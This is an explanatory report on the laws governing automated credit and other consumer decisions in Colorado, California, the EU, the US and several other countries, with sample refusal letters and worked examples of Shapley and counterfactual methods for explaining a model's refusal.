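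Unlike the 2024 law, the Act doesn't expressly require the lender to give the principal reasons for the refusal. The October draft of the rules left this unclear. Mondaq notes that the draft removed a standalone requirement to state principal reasons but kept the phrase in several examples, and National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) concluded that notices would still have to give principal reasons. The missing requirement matters little for loans, because federal credit law already requires lenders to give reasons, but rejected job candidates have no comparable federal right. Lenders can also use their federal notice in Colorado if they add what the Act requires, though at the October hearing financial firms complained that the two sets of rules overlap and might conflict.

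The applicant can also ask how to get the data behind the decision and correct factual errors in it. The right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If the missed payment in the example is a credit bureau's mistake, the applicant can have the record corrected but can't demand a different score. The right to human review matters more because the applicant needs the lender to decide again. The October draft would also have required a company to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while it corrected the data.

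The Act's definition of human review requires a trained reviewer who can approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output, and not default to that output. A reviewer who can only rerun the same model on the same file does not meet this definition.

But the company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the adopted rules, the factors that determine this include the possible harm to the consumer, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. The October draft also presumed review to be reasonable if the original decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as shelter or required medical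 care.

The example lender would struggle to meet that burden. If one in ten of the 400 applicants it refuses each day asked for a review, and each review took 20 minutes, it would need fewer than two full-time reviewers. The qualifier is more likely to help very small organisations. Colorado's law covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits, so a housing charity with four employees might reasonably say that nobody on its staff is qualified to review a tenant-screening score.

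Lenders objected more to the timetable. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), which represents consumer lenders, argued that a review function with trained staff, access to evidence and proper records "cannot responsibly be created in a matter of weeks". The complaint is fair about the detailed requirements, because the department adopted its rules 43 days before the Act applies. But the legislature had set out the basic duty in May, and a lender could have started hiring and training reviewers then. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

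The October draft gave a company 45 days to finish a review. An applicant who learns of a refusal on day 30 and asks for a review immediately could wait until day 75, even if the company meets its deadlines.

### Who can enforce the Colorado Act

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's notice and review duties. If the lender ignores a request, the applicant can complain but can't sue under the Act, though anyone who suspects discrimination can still sue under older laws. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming the work takes 0.4 of a full-time job. That seems very little for a law that covers every Colorado lender, landlord and employer that uses scoring software.

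If a company can still fix a violation, the attorney general must give it 60 days to do so before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The department has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but businesses found this promise too vague to rely on. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) points out that a policy statement doesn't bind later enforcement decisions, and asks for the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules.

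A lawsuit may delay enforcement anyway. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued the attorney general over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later, the US Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. On 27 April, the court recorded an agreement at the request of both xAI and the state. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the attorney general will not investigate or prosecute violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The agreement also covers any replacement law.

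xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), which would be 17 December if the count began on 19 November. It may decide not to. If it does, and the court rules in March, for example, the attorney general could apparently never pursue a lender for ignoring a request in January. The Act would still apply from 1 January, but a refused applicant would have nobody to enforce it for them.

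The Justice Department's argument was about a law that required companies to prevent discrimination, which the new Act does not. xAI would have to challenge the remaining requirements, mainly notices, corrections and reviews. It could perhaps argue that the state is compelling companies to speak, but courts have often upheld requirements to give customers factual information.

### The federal effort against state AI laws

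The Justice Department intervened as part of a wider federal effort. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have such laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. Congress has been reluctant, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

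Supporters of a single national rule reasonably argue that it would reduce costs. A lender that operates in fifty states could face fifty different notices and review procedures, and the burden would be greatest for small lenders. But the administration has attacked state laws before Congress has replaced them. If the task force won every case, a job candidate rejected by software would lose the state's protection.

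This federal pressure probably wasn't the main cause of Colorado's retreat, though it may have made legislators less willing to defend the old law. Colorado's own businesses and governor had wanted changes since 2024, and a working group of companies and consumer advocates proposed the replacement in March 2026, before xAI sued.

### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or health care. They don't cover insurance or, in general, the price of a service.

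California's threshold is much higher than Colorado's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison of the two states published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the central test is whether the technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The technology doesn't meet that test if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employee with 72 seconds per file probably couldn't do all this, so the rules would still apply. If a loan officer really studied the file, the rules would not apply, and the applicant would lose every right they provide.

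Before using the system, a covered business must tell people what the system does, which kinds of personal information affect its output, and what happens if they opt out. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. This is a fuller explanation than Colorado guarantees.

People can also opt out, in which case the business must decide by some other method. The business can avoid offering this by letting people appeal to a human who has authority to overturn the decision. A lender would choose appeals because they require fewer staff. If one in ten of 1,000 daily applicants opted out and each case took 20 minutes, the lender would need about four employees, compared with fewer than two if one in ten of the 400 refused applicants appealed. Because only people who know they were refused would appeal, appeals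 are more useful to each person who asks, but they leave the original refusal entirely to software.

The rules cover less ordinary lending than their list of covered decisions suggests, though, because California's privacy law excludes personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That includes most of what people put in a personal loan application. A sole trader applying for a business loan is more likely to benefit. The privacy law also excludes most medical records, and it applies only to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in data.

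### Brazil, Quebec, South Korea and China

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, took effect in September 2020. Article 20 lets a person request a review of a decision based solely on automated processing that affects their interests, and it names credit profiles as an example. If asked, the company must also give clear information about its criteria and procedures. It can withhold trade secrets, but the national data protection authority, the ANPD, may then audit the system for discrimination.

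Brazilian law does not require the reviewer to be human. The version that Congress passed in 2018 required a natural person, but an emergency measure removed that requirement. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change. He claimed in his veto message that compulsory human review would make many start-ups' business plans unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. The example lender could apparently satisfy the law by running the file through software again. That would help if the missed payment had been corrected in the meantime, but not if the model were at fault.

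Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy law, in force since September 2023, applies to any decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information, however minor. The company must disclose the automation no later than when it announces the decision. On request, it must also give the reasons, the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision, and the personal information it used. This right to an explanation is clearer than in any of the American laws outside credit. The person can have the information corrected and can put their case to an employee "in a position to review the decision", but the section doesn't oblige that employee to change anything or to reply with reasons. The Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator, can fine companies that ignore the section.

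Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, covers decisions by fully automated systems, including AI. A person can ask for an explanation or a review, and can refuse a decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. If someone validly refuses, the company must stop applying the decision or make it again with human involvement. The right to refuse does not apply if the company relied on the person's consent, a specific law, or the needs of a contract. A lender can usually rely on one of these, so a borrower who is denied credit can usually ask only for an explanation or a review under this article. Since 2020, a separate credit information law has also let borrowers submit favourable information and ask for a new calculation.

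Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major impact on their rights and interests, and can refuse to let the company decide solely by automated means. Unlike South Korea's law, Article 24 has no exception for contracts. It doesn't specify what happens after a refusal, so a lender might offer a human decision or decline to deal with the person.

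Article 24 also prohibits companies that use automated decision-making from treating individuals unreasonably differently in prices and other terms. Chinese consumers had complained for years about apps that charged loyal customers more than new ones. The ban restricts outcomes directly, whereas nearly everything else in these laws gives people a procedure for questioning them. It applies whether or not the customer finds out and objects. Its scope depends heavily on the meaning of "unreasonable," which the article doesn't define. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement, and someone whose request a company rejects can go to court.

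### The laws side by side

The table compares the duties that matter to a refused or overcharged customer. The wording of the test for a solely automated decision varies slightly from law to law.

| Law | Trigger | Explanation | Human review | Who enforces | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Logic involved and likely consequences, on request | On request, if the company relies on a contract or consent | National data protection authorities; courts | May 2018 |
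| EU: AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | Output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision, on request | Oversight of the system, but no individual right to a review | National authorities | Explanation: August 2026, though disputed; oversight: December 2027 |
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Information about the decision taken | On request | ICO; courts | February 2026 |
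| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Output that materially influences a listed decision, even if a person decides | Role of the technology within 30 days; details on request | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable | Attorney general only | January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| California: privacy agency's rules | Technology that substantially replaces human judgment in a listed decision | Notice before use; logic and output on request | Opt-out, or an appeal to a human instead | Privacy agency; attorney general | Compliance from January 2027 |
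| Brazil: LGPD, Article 20 | Solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | Criteria and procedures, on request | Review on request, but not necessarily by a human | ANPD; courts | September 2020 |
| Quebec: private-sector privacy law, section 12.1 | Any solely automated decision using personal information | Notice with the decision; reasons and principal factors on request | Chance to put one's case to an employee who can review | Commission d'accès à l'information | September 2023 |
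| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | Fully automated decision; significant effect needed for the right to refuse | On request | Review on request; human involvement after a valid refusal | Personal Information Protection Commission | March 2024 |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decision with major impact; the price rule has no such threshold | On request | Right to refuse a solely automated decision | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies; courts | November 2021 |

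## What must a refused loan applicant be told?

A lender in the United States must give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, which lenders provide as a short list of factors. A company in the European Union that automates the refusal must describe how it used the applicant's data if the applicant asks. A letter that satisfies one law can therefore breach the other. Additional EU rules for consumer loans began to apply on 20 November 2026.

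### The American list of reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. A lender that has to write down its reasons finds it harder to hide prejudice, and the applicant learns what to fix or dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules in Regulation B. They cover both business and personal loans, whether software or a person made the decision.

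The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The letter can either give the reasons or explain how to ask for them. If the applicant has to ask, they have 60 days to do so and the lender has 30 days from the request to answer, according to the sample letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. If both sides use all their time, the applicant learns the reasons 120 days after completing the application.

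The reasons must be specific. Under Regulation B, a lender can't merely cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the passage. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because it looks odd. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. It allows several ways of choosing them, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average.

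The reasons must also come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the example applicant failed a fixed rule because debt payments reached 40% of income, the letter must give that factor. If the applicant failed on the model's score, it must give factors from the model. If the score fell in a grey band and a loan officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review.

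However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short. The sample form offers phrases such as "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". Those two would lawfully explain the example applicant's refusal if the model had relied mainly on the debt payments and the missed payment. The applicant would not learn that 40% was too high, or which payment the lender had in mind. Even a bare label can be useful, though, because someone who has never missed a payment would see that the record contained a mistake.

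Borrowers who accept worse terms than they asked for fall outside these rules, because Regulation B doesn't treat an accepted counteroffer as an adverse action. A person who asked for a loan at 12% and accepted one at 19% has no right under Regulation B to learn why.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit bureau's report must name the bureau and explain that the bureau did not make the decision. It must also tell the applicant of the right to request a free copy of the report within 60 days and the right to dispute errors in it. These duties also apply to employers, landlords and insurers who use such reports.

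If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score, its date, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score. It must add a fifth factor if the number of recent credit enquiries was a key factor.

The key factors explain the score, which may have little to do with the refusal. Suppose the missed payment lowered the example applicant's bureau score, but the lender refused the loan under its fixed rule on debt. A letter that listed only the key factors would lead the applicant to dispute the missed payment, and the refusal would stand even if the dispute succeeded. The CFPB's commentary therefore treats the two disclosures as separate, and the key factors can't replace the reasons that ECOA requires.

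### The withdrawn circulars

Regulation B dates from a time of simple scorecards, and lenders with more complicated models wondered how far it applied to them. The CFPB answered in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. A lender therefore can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't work out why the model refuses them.

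Under the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender could rely on the sample form's checklist only if the ticked reasons were specific and were the real principal reasons. This applied even when the real reason might surprise the applicant, for instance because it came from data that don't normally appear in a credit file. If a model led to a refusal because of the shops where someone used a card, the lender could not tick only "Limited credit experience".

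The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The agency said it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also said that it was cutting back enforcement, that companies had no strong reason to rely on non-binding documents, and that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents and observes that the withdrawal notice doesn't question the content of any of them. This is slightly generous to the circulars, because the CFPB did complain that much of its old guidance went beyond the statutes, although neither of its two examples was about refusing credit.

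The withdrawal changed the law very little, because the circulars interpreted duties that remain in the Act and in Regulation B, neither of which has an exception for complicated models. The warning that a lender can't simply tick the closest reason on the form is also in the regulation's own appendix. A lender that made its letters less specific after May 2025 took a risk, since state attorneys general and other regulators can still act, and applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. But few people would sue over a vague letter about a small loan, so the loss of an active federal enforcer probably matters more than the loss of the circulars.

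### What the April 2026 rule removed

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to the agency's summary page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendments removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. They took effect on 21 July.

Under the effects test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. According to the old commentary, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a practice that looked neutral but had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful. The exception was a practice that met a legitimate business need the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. Under the new text of Regulation B, ECOA contains no such test. Using a neutral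 factor now breaches the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for something like race or sex, intending to treat people differently.

Lenders must still give reasons for a refusal. NCLC, a fierce critic of the rule, lists adverse action notices among the parts of Regulation B that the CFPB left alone. But a letter of reasons can't replace the effects test. Suppose a model gives points for long unbroken employment and therefore refuses more women than men who would have repaid equally well. A refused woman's letter gives "length of employment" as the reason. That is true and complete, but she can't see the pattern from her letter, because it appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Until July, a regulator might have made that comparison under Regulation B.

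Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Perera (2026) reported in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* that the CFPB has asked the judge to uphold the rule. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the other case on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from NCLC, which is helping to represent them.

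The dispute is about the wording of the 1974 Act. The CFPB argues that a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex covers only intentional discrimination. NCLC replies that the Supreme Court read similar words in employment law to cover effects, that Congress had that reading in mind, and that regulators accepted it for 50 years. Consumer Finance Monitor thinks that the Act lacks the wording that usually supports the effects test, and that the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB. The agency's textual argument is serious, but 50 years of contrary practice, much of it the government's own, also matter. Whatever the result, the Fair Housing Act still allows claims about unintended effects in mortgage lending, and some states' laws allow them for other loans.

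### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved".

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses credit automatically, had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had good reason to suspect a mistake but no way to find it.

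CK complained to Austria's data protection authority. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic of the automated decision nor properly explained why it couldn't. That ruling was final, but it did not settle what the firm had to hand over. When CK tried to enforce it, the case reached the administrative court in Vienna, which referred the question to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU answered three years later.

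According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. The words "actually applied" rule out a general description of how credit scoring works. The court linked this duty to the right to contest an automated decision.

A company can't meet the duty by handing over its formula. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The example applicant would learn nothing from a page of coefficients for thirty variables. So the company doesn't normally need to disclose the formula, as long as it explains in plain words what the formula did with the person's data. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the judgment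 requires detailed information on data "and formulas", but the reference to formulas is misleading.

The court suggested a more useful approach, a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. It said only that this "could" be appropriate, so a company may use another method that serves the same purpose.

Companies often answer such requests by claiming a trade secret, as SCHUFA did. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant gets to see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. The authority might let the example lender keep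 its weights secret but order it to reveal the main factors.

This is an improvement for applicants because the company can no longer decide for itself what to keep secret. But the process is slow, and an applicant who needs a loan this month gains little from a ruling next year. The court also didn't explain how authorities should cope if many companies send them confidential models.

The applicant may have to ask the company that produced the credit assessment instead of the lender. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, notes that the *SCHUFA* ruling covers cases like CK's, so CK had a claim against Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment. The example lender calculates its own score, so the applicant can ask the lender.

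### The new Consumer Credit Directive

Under the GDPR, applicants have to ask for an explanation, and they have no right to one if an employee genuinely took the decision. Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) eases both restrictions for personal loans of up to €100,000. A lender that refuses someone must tell them without delay. If it assessed them automatically, it must also say so and explain their right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

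The applicant can then demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the refusal. These rights apply whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer studies the score and reaches their own decision. Article 86 of the AI Act therefore adds little for consumer loans.

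The Directive doesn't require the refusal letter to give the principal reasons, so a European applicant may have to write back to learn them, whereas a full American notice includes them.

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which governments had to pass by 20 November 2025. France did so that September, but several other governments missed the deadline. If the national law is late, an applicant generally can't enforce the Directive against a private lender, because directives by themselves bind only states. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The applicant could in theory seek compensation from the state, but hardly anyone would do that over a small loan. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so the rights from *Dun & Bradstreet* don't depend on these national laws.

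### Two letters to the same applicant

Suppose the example lender has no fixed rule on debt payments, and its model refused the applicant because of the debt payments and the missed payment. The figures and names in both letters are invented. This one is deficient:

> Thank you for applying for a loan of 5,000. We regret that we cannot approve your application, because it did not reach the score our lending policy requires. When we assess applications, we look at income, existing debts, payment history, length of employment and information from credit bureaus. Our scoring method is confidential, so we cannot discuss individual results. You are welcome to apply again in six months.

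This one is adequate:

> We have refused your application of 1 December for a loan of 5,000. Software made this decision, and no employee has looked at your application.
>
> The software estimated that you had an 88% chance of repaying the loan. We lend at 90% or more. Two things lowered your result most:
>
> - Your debt payments take up 40% of your income (12,000 out of 30,000 a year). The income figure comes from your application and the debt figure from North Bureau.
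> - North Bureau's records show that you missed a credit card payment in March.
>
> We would have approved the loan if your debt payments had been 35% of your income, or if there had been no missed payment. We also used your length of employment and the age of your oldest account, which made much less difference.
>
> If any of this is wrong, or there is something else we should know, reply to this letter and attach any evidence, such as a bank statement. An employee with the power to approve the loan will review your application.
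>
> North Bureau did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of your report if you ask North Bureau within 60 days, and you can dispute any errors in it. [North Bureau's address and telephone number, our own contact details, a notice of your rights against discrimination, and the regulator's address.]

The deficient letter violates Regulation B because the only reason it gives is the score. The list of things the lender looks at doesn't fix this, since the same list would appear in every letter. The letter also breaches the FCRA by not naming the credit bureau. An American lender could lawfully have left out the reasons if it had told the applicant how to request them.

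In the EU, the missing explanation would not by itself breach the GDPR's right of access, which applies when the applicant makes a request. If the applicant did ask, the sentence about confidentiality would cause trouble, because the lender can't settle the question of confidentiality alone. The letter fails Article 18 of the Directive immediately because it mentions neither the automated assessment nor any way to contest it.

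The adequate letter gives more than American law requires. The two phrases from the sample form, the bureau's details and the required notices would have been enough. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, they would not be enough if the applicant asked for an explanation, because they don't show how the lender used the data. The adequate letter shows this, and it also covers the human assessment and how to contest the refusal. A strict regulator could still ask for a sentence about the risks of automated assessment, because the letter doesn't mention them and Article 18 lets the applicant demand that information.

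If the lender did apply its 40% rule, the letter would have to give that rule instead and leave out the missed payment and the estimate of repayment. The letter's accuracy also depends on how well the lender knows what lowered the score, which is hard to establish for a complex model.

Lenders may object that such letters help applicants game the system and competitors copy the model. Gaming seems a weak worry when the factor is debt, since someone who pays off part of their debt usually becomes a safer borrower. It is more serious for factors that people can change easily without becoming any likelier to repay. A competitor could learn very little about the model from a single letter, but a fair amount from several thousand. A cautious lender could leave out the 88% and 90%, which neither body of law clearly requires, and keep the two reasons and the sentence about what would have changed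 the result.

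## How are reasons drawn from a model, and can they be trusted?

On an old scorecard, an employee could read the reasons for a refusal off a column of points. A modern model may combine hundreds of decision trees, so lenders use a second piece of software to work out the reasons. That software can be wrong, and the applicant can't check it. A more basic difficulty is that the reasons depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with, even in a model with three inputs that anyone can calculate by hand.

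### One refusal, two lists of reasons

Suppose the example lender uses the following model. It is invented, and harsher than the one behind the two letters in the previous section.

z = 1.5 + 0.04 × income − 4 × debt share − 0.7 × missed payments

Income is in thousands a year, the debt share is the fraction of income that goes on debt payments, and the model counts payments missed in the past year. The score z converts to a probability of repayment through the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 2.2, which means a 90% chance of repayment. The applicant earns 30,000, spends 40% of it on debt and missed one payment:

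z = 1.5 + 1.2 − 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.4

That is a 60% chance of repayment, and the applicant is 1.8 points short. To explain the shortfall, the lender has to compare the applicant with someone else. The table shows two comparisons, first with a typical approved borrower and then with a typical applicant.

| | Refused applicant | Typical approved borrower | Points lost by comparison | Typical applicant | Points lost by comparison |
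|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 45 | 0.6 | 32 | 0.08 |
| Debt share | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Score | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Compared with the approved borrower, the applicant loses most on debt, slightly less on the missed payment and slightly less again on income, so a letter with two reasons would list debt and the missed payment. Compared with the typical applicant, only the missed payment counts against the applicant, and their debt share is a slight advantage. The arithmetic is exact in both comparisons.

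American rules accept either comparison. The official commentary on Regulation B gives two example methods, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a comparison close to the cut-off, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the person instead of approving them. The example supports them. The typical applicant scores 1.1 and would also receive a refusal, so that comparison explains only how one refused person differs from another. (An average applicant can fall below the cut-off even when the lender approves most people, if the others fall far short.)

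The applicant can't learn from either list how to get the loan. Without the missed payment, the score would be 1.1. If the applicant paid off every debt but still had the missed payment on file, it would be 2.0. An applicant who fully fixed only one of the two stated reasons would therefore be refused again. The score would reach exactly 2.2 if the applicant halved the debt share to 20%, had no missed payment and earned 37,500.

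### Sharing out a joint effect

The model above adds up its inputs, so the points lost on each one are easy to calculate. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows that this also works when each input has its own curve and the model adds the results. An input's contribution is then the difference between the curve's value for the applicant and its value for the comparison person. The paper is mainly about models where inputs interact. Nair and colleagues worked at the US bank Wells Fargo.

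Suppose the example model subtracts another 0.6 points when someone has both a debt share above 35% and a missed payment. The applicant's score drops to −0.2, which is 2.7 below the approved borrower's. The debt and the missed payment caused the extra 0.6 together, so the lender needs a rule for dividing it between them.

The usual rule comes from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Start with the approved borrower's file and replace its values with the applicant's one at a time. If the debt share changes before the missed payment, it costs 0.8 points. If it changes afterwards, it also triggers the extra penalty and costs 1.4. Each order is equally likely, so debt gets the average, 1.1. By the same method the missed payment gets 1.0 and income keeps its 0.6, and the three add up to 2.7. In general, factor k receives

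φ_k = Σ_S [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

K is the number of factors, and S runs over every set of factors that doesn't include k. The term v(S) is the shortfall when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have the comparison person's. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before k. With three factors, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other factors, and 1/6 when S contains only one of them.

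An exact calculation requires the model's score for every mixture of the two files. Three inputs produce eight mixtures, but thirty produce more than a billion. Nair and colleagues need only 1,740 evaluations for thirty inputs when the model's inputs interact only in pairs. Other lenders group related inputs or use software that approximates the answer. The best-known software, SHAP, compares the applicant with an average over many people instead of a single reference person.

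Shapley shares look authoritative because they always add up to the whole shortfall. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that adding up doesn't make the comparison appropriate, and that a group's share may not identify the reason to put in the letter. If "revolving credit" gets the largest share, the problem could be a high balance or a low limit, and the borrower can usually do more about the balance.

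The shares can also hide what an applicant most needs to know. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit cards together add 4 points of risk but add nothing separately. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each on its own. Shapley's rule gives the two interacting factors 2 points each, so a letter with two reasons mentions the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting the card figure alone would remove all 4 points. If that figure was a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

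Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone doesn't solve this either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one changes nothing, so the ranking would give neither any importance.

### Finding a change that works

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people something like "your income was £30,000, and if it had been £45,000 we would have offered you a loan". The lender doesn't have to describe how the model works. It only has to search for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would produce the desired score:

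minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ the altered data, f the model and y′ the target score. The search raises λ until the altered file gets close enough to the target. The distance d adds up the changes after scaling each of them:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely people vary on input k. An income change of 5,000 therefore counts for less if incomes vary a lot. With this measure, the explanation also tends to change only a few inputs, which keeps it short.

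The result depends on the scaling. This example uses the original three-input model and counts clearing the missed payment as one step. The lender has to choose that scale itself, because the MAD is zero if most people have no missed payments. If the MAD is 8,000 for income and 10 percentage points for the debt share, the nearest approved case has no missed payment and a debt share of 12.5%. If the MAD for income is 12,000 instead, the nearest approved case has no missed payment and an income of 57,500. Besides the missed payment, the applicant would be told about debt in the first case and income in the second, though neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

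Wachter and colleagues saw how much scaling matters when they used counterfactuals to explain a small neural network that predicted law students' grades. With an unscaled distance, the search produced impossible grade averages, such as −1.6. It also gave people fractional values for race, so the researchers restricted race to the two values in the data. The counterfactuals for black students then changed their race to white, which revealed that the network was using race. The researchers suggest giving people several counterfactuals, which seems wise whenever the nearest one depends on an arbitrary choice.

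The formula also assumes that one input can change while the rest stay the same. Under that assumption, the example applicant would need to earn 75,000 to get the loan through income alone. But if debt payments stayed at 12,000 a year, a higher income would also reduce the debt share, so an income of about 56,300 would be enough. Wachter and colleagues accept this weakness, arguing that a lender can't reasonably build and explain a full account of cause and effect, and that applicants can use counterfactuals to check their data without such an account.

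For someone planning what to do next, this matters more. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restrict the search to things the person can do:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a set of changes, f(x + a) = +1 means that the model approves the person after those changes, and A(x) is the list of changes available to that person. The list can exclude lowering someone's age or closing half a credit card. One of the paper's cost measures is the largest number of percentiles that the person must move on any input, so a cost of 0.25 means overtaking a quarter of the population on at least one input. Unlike attribution, this method can prove that no available change would work. Suppose the example applicant can realistically halve the debt share and get a 10% pay rise. Even after the missed payment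 drops out of the one-year count, the score would be only 2.02, so an honest lender would tell the applicant that no realistic step leads to approval for now.

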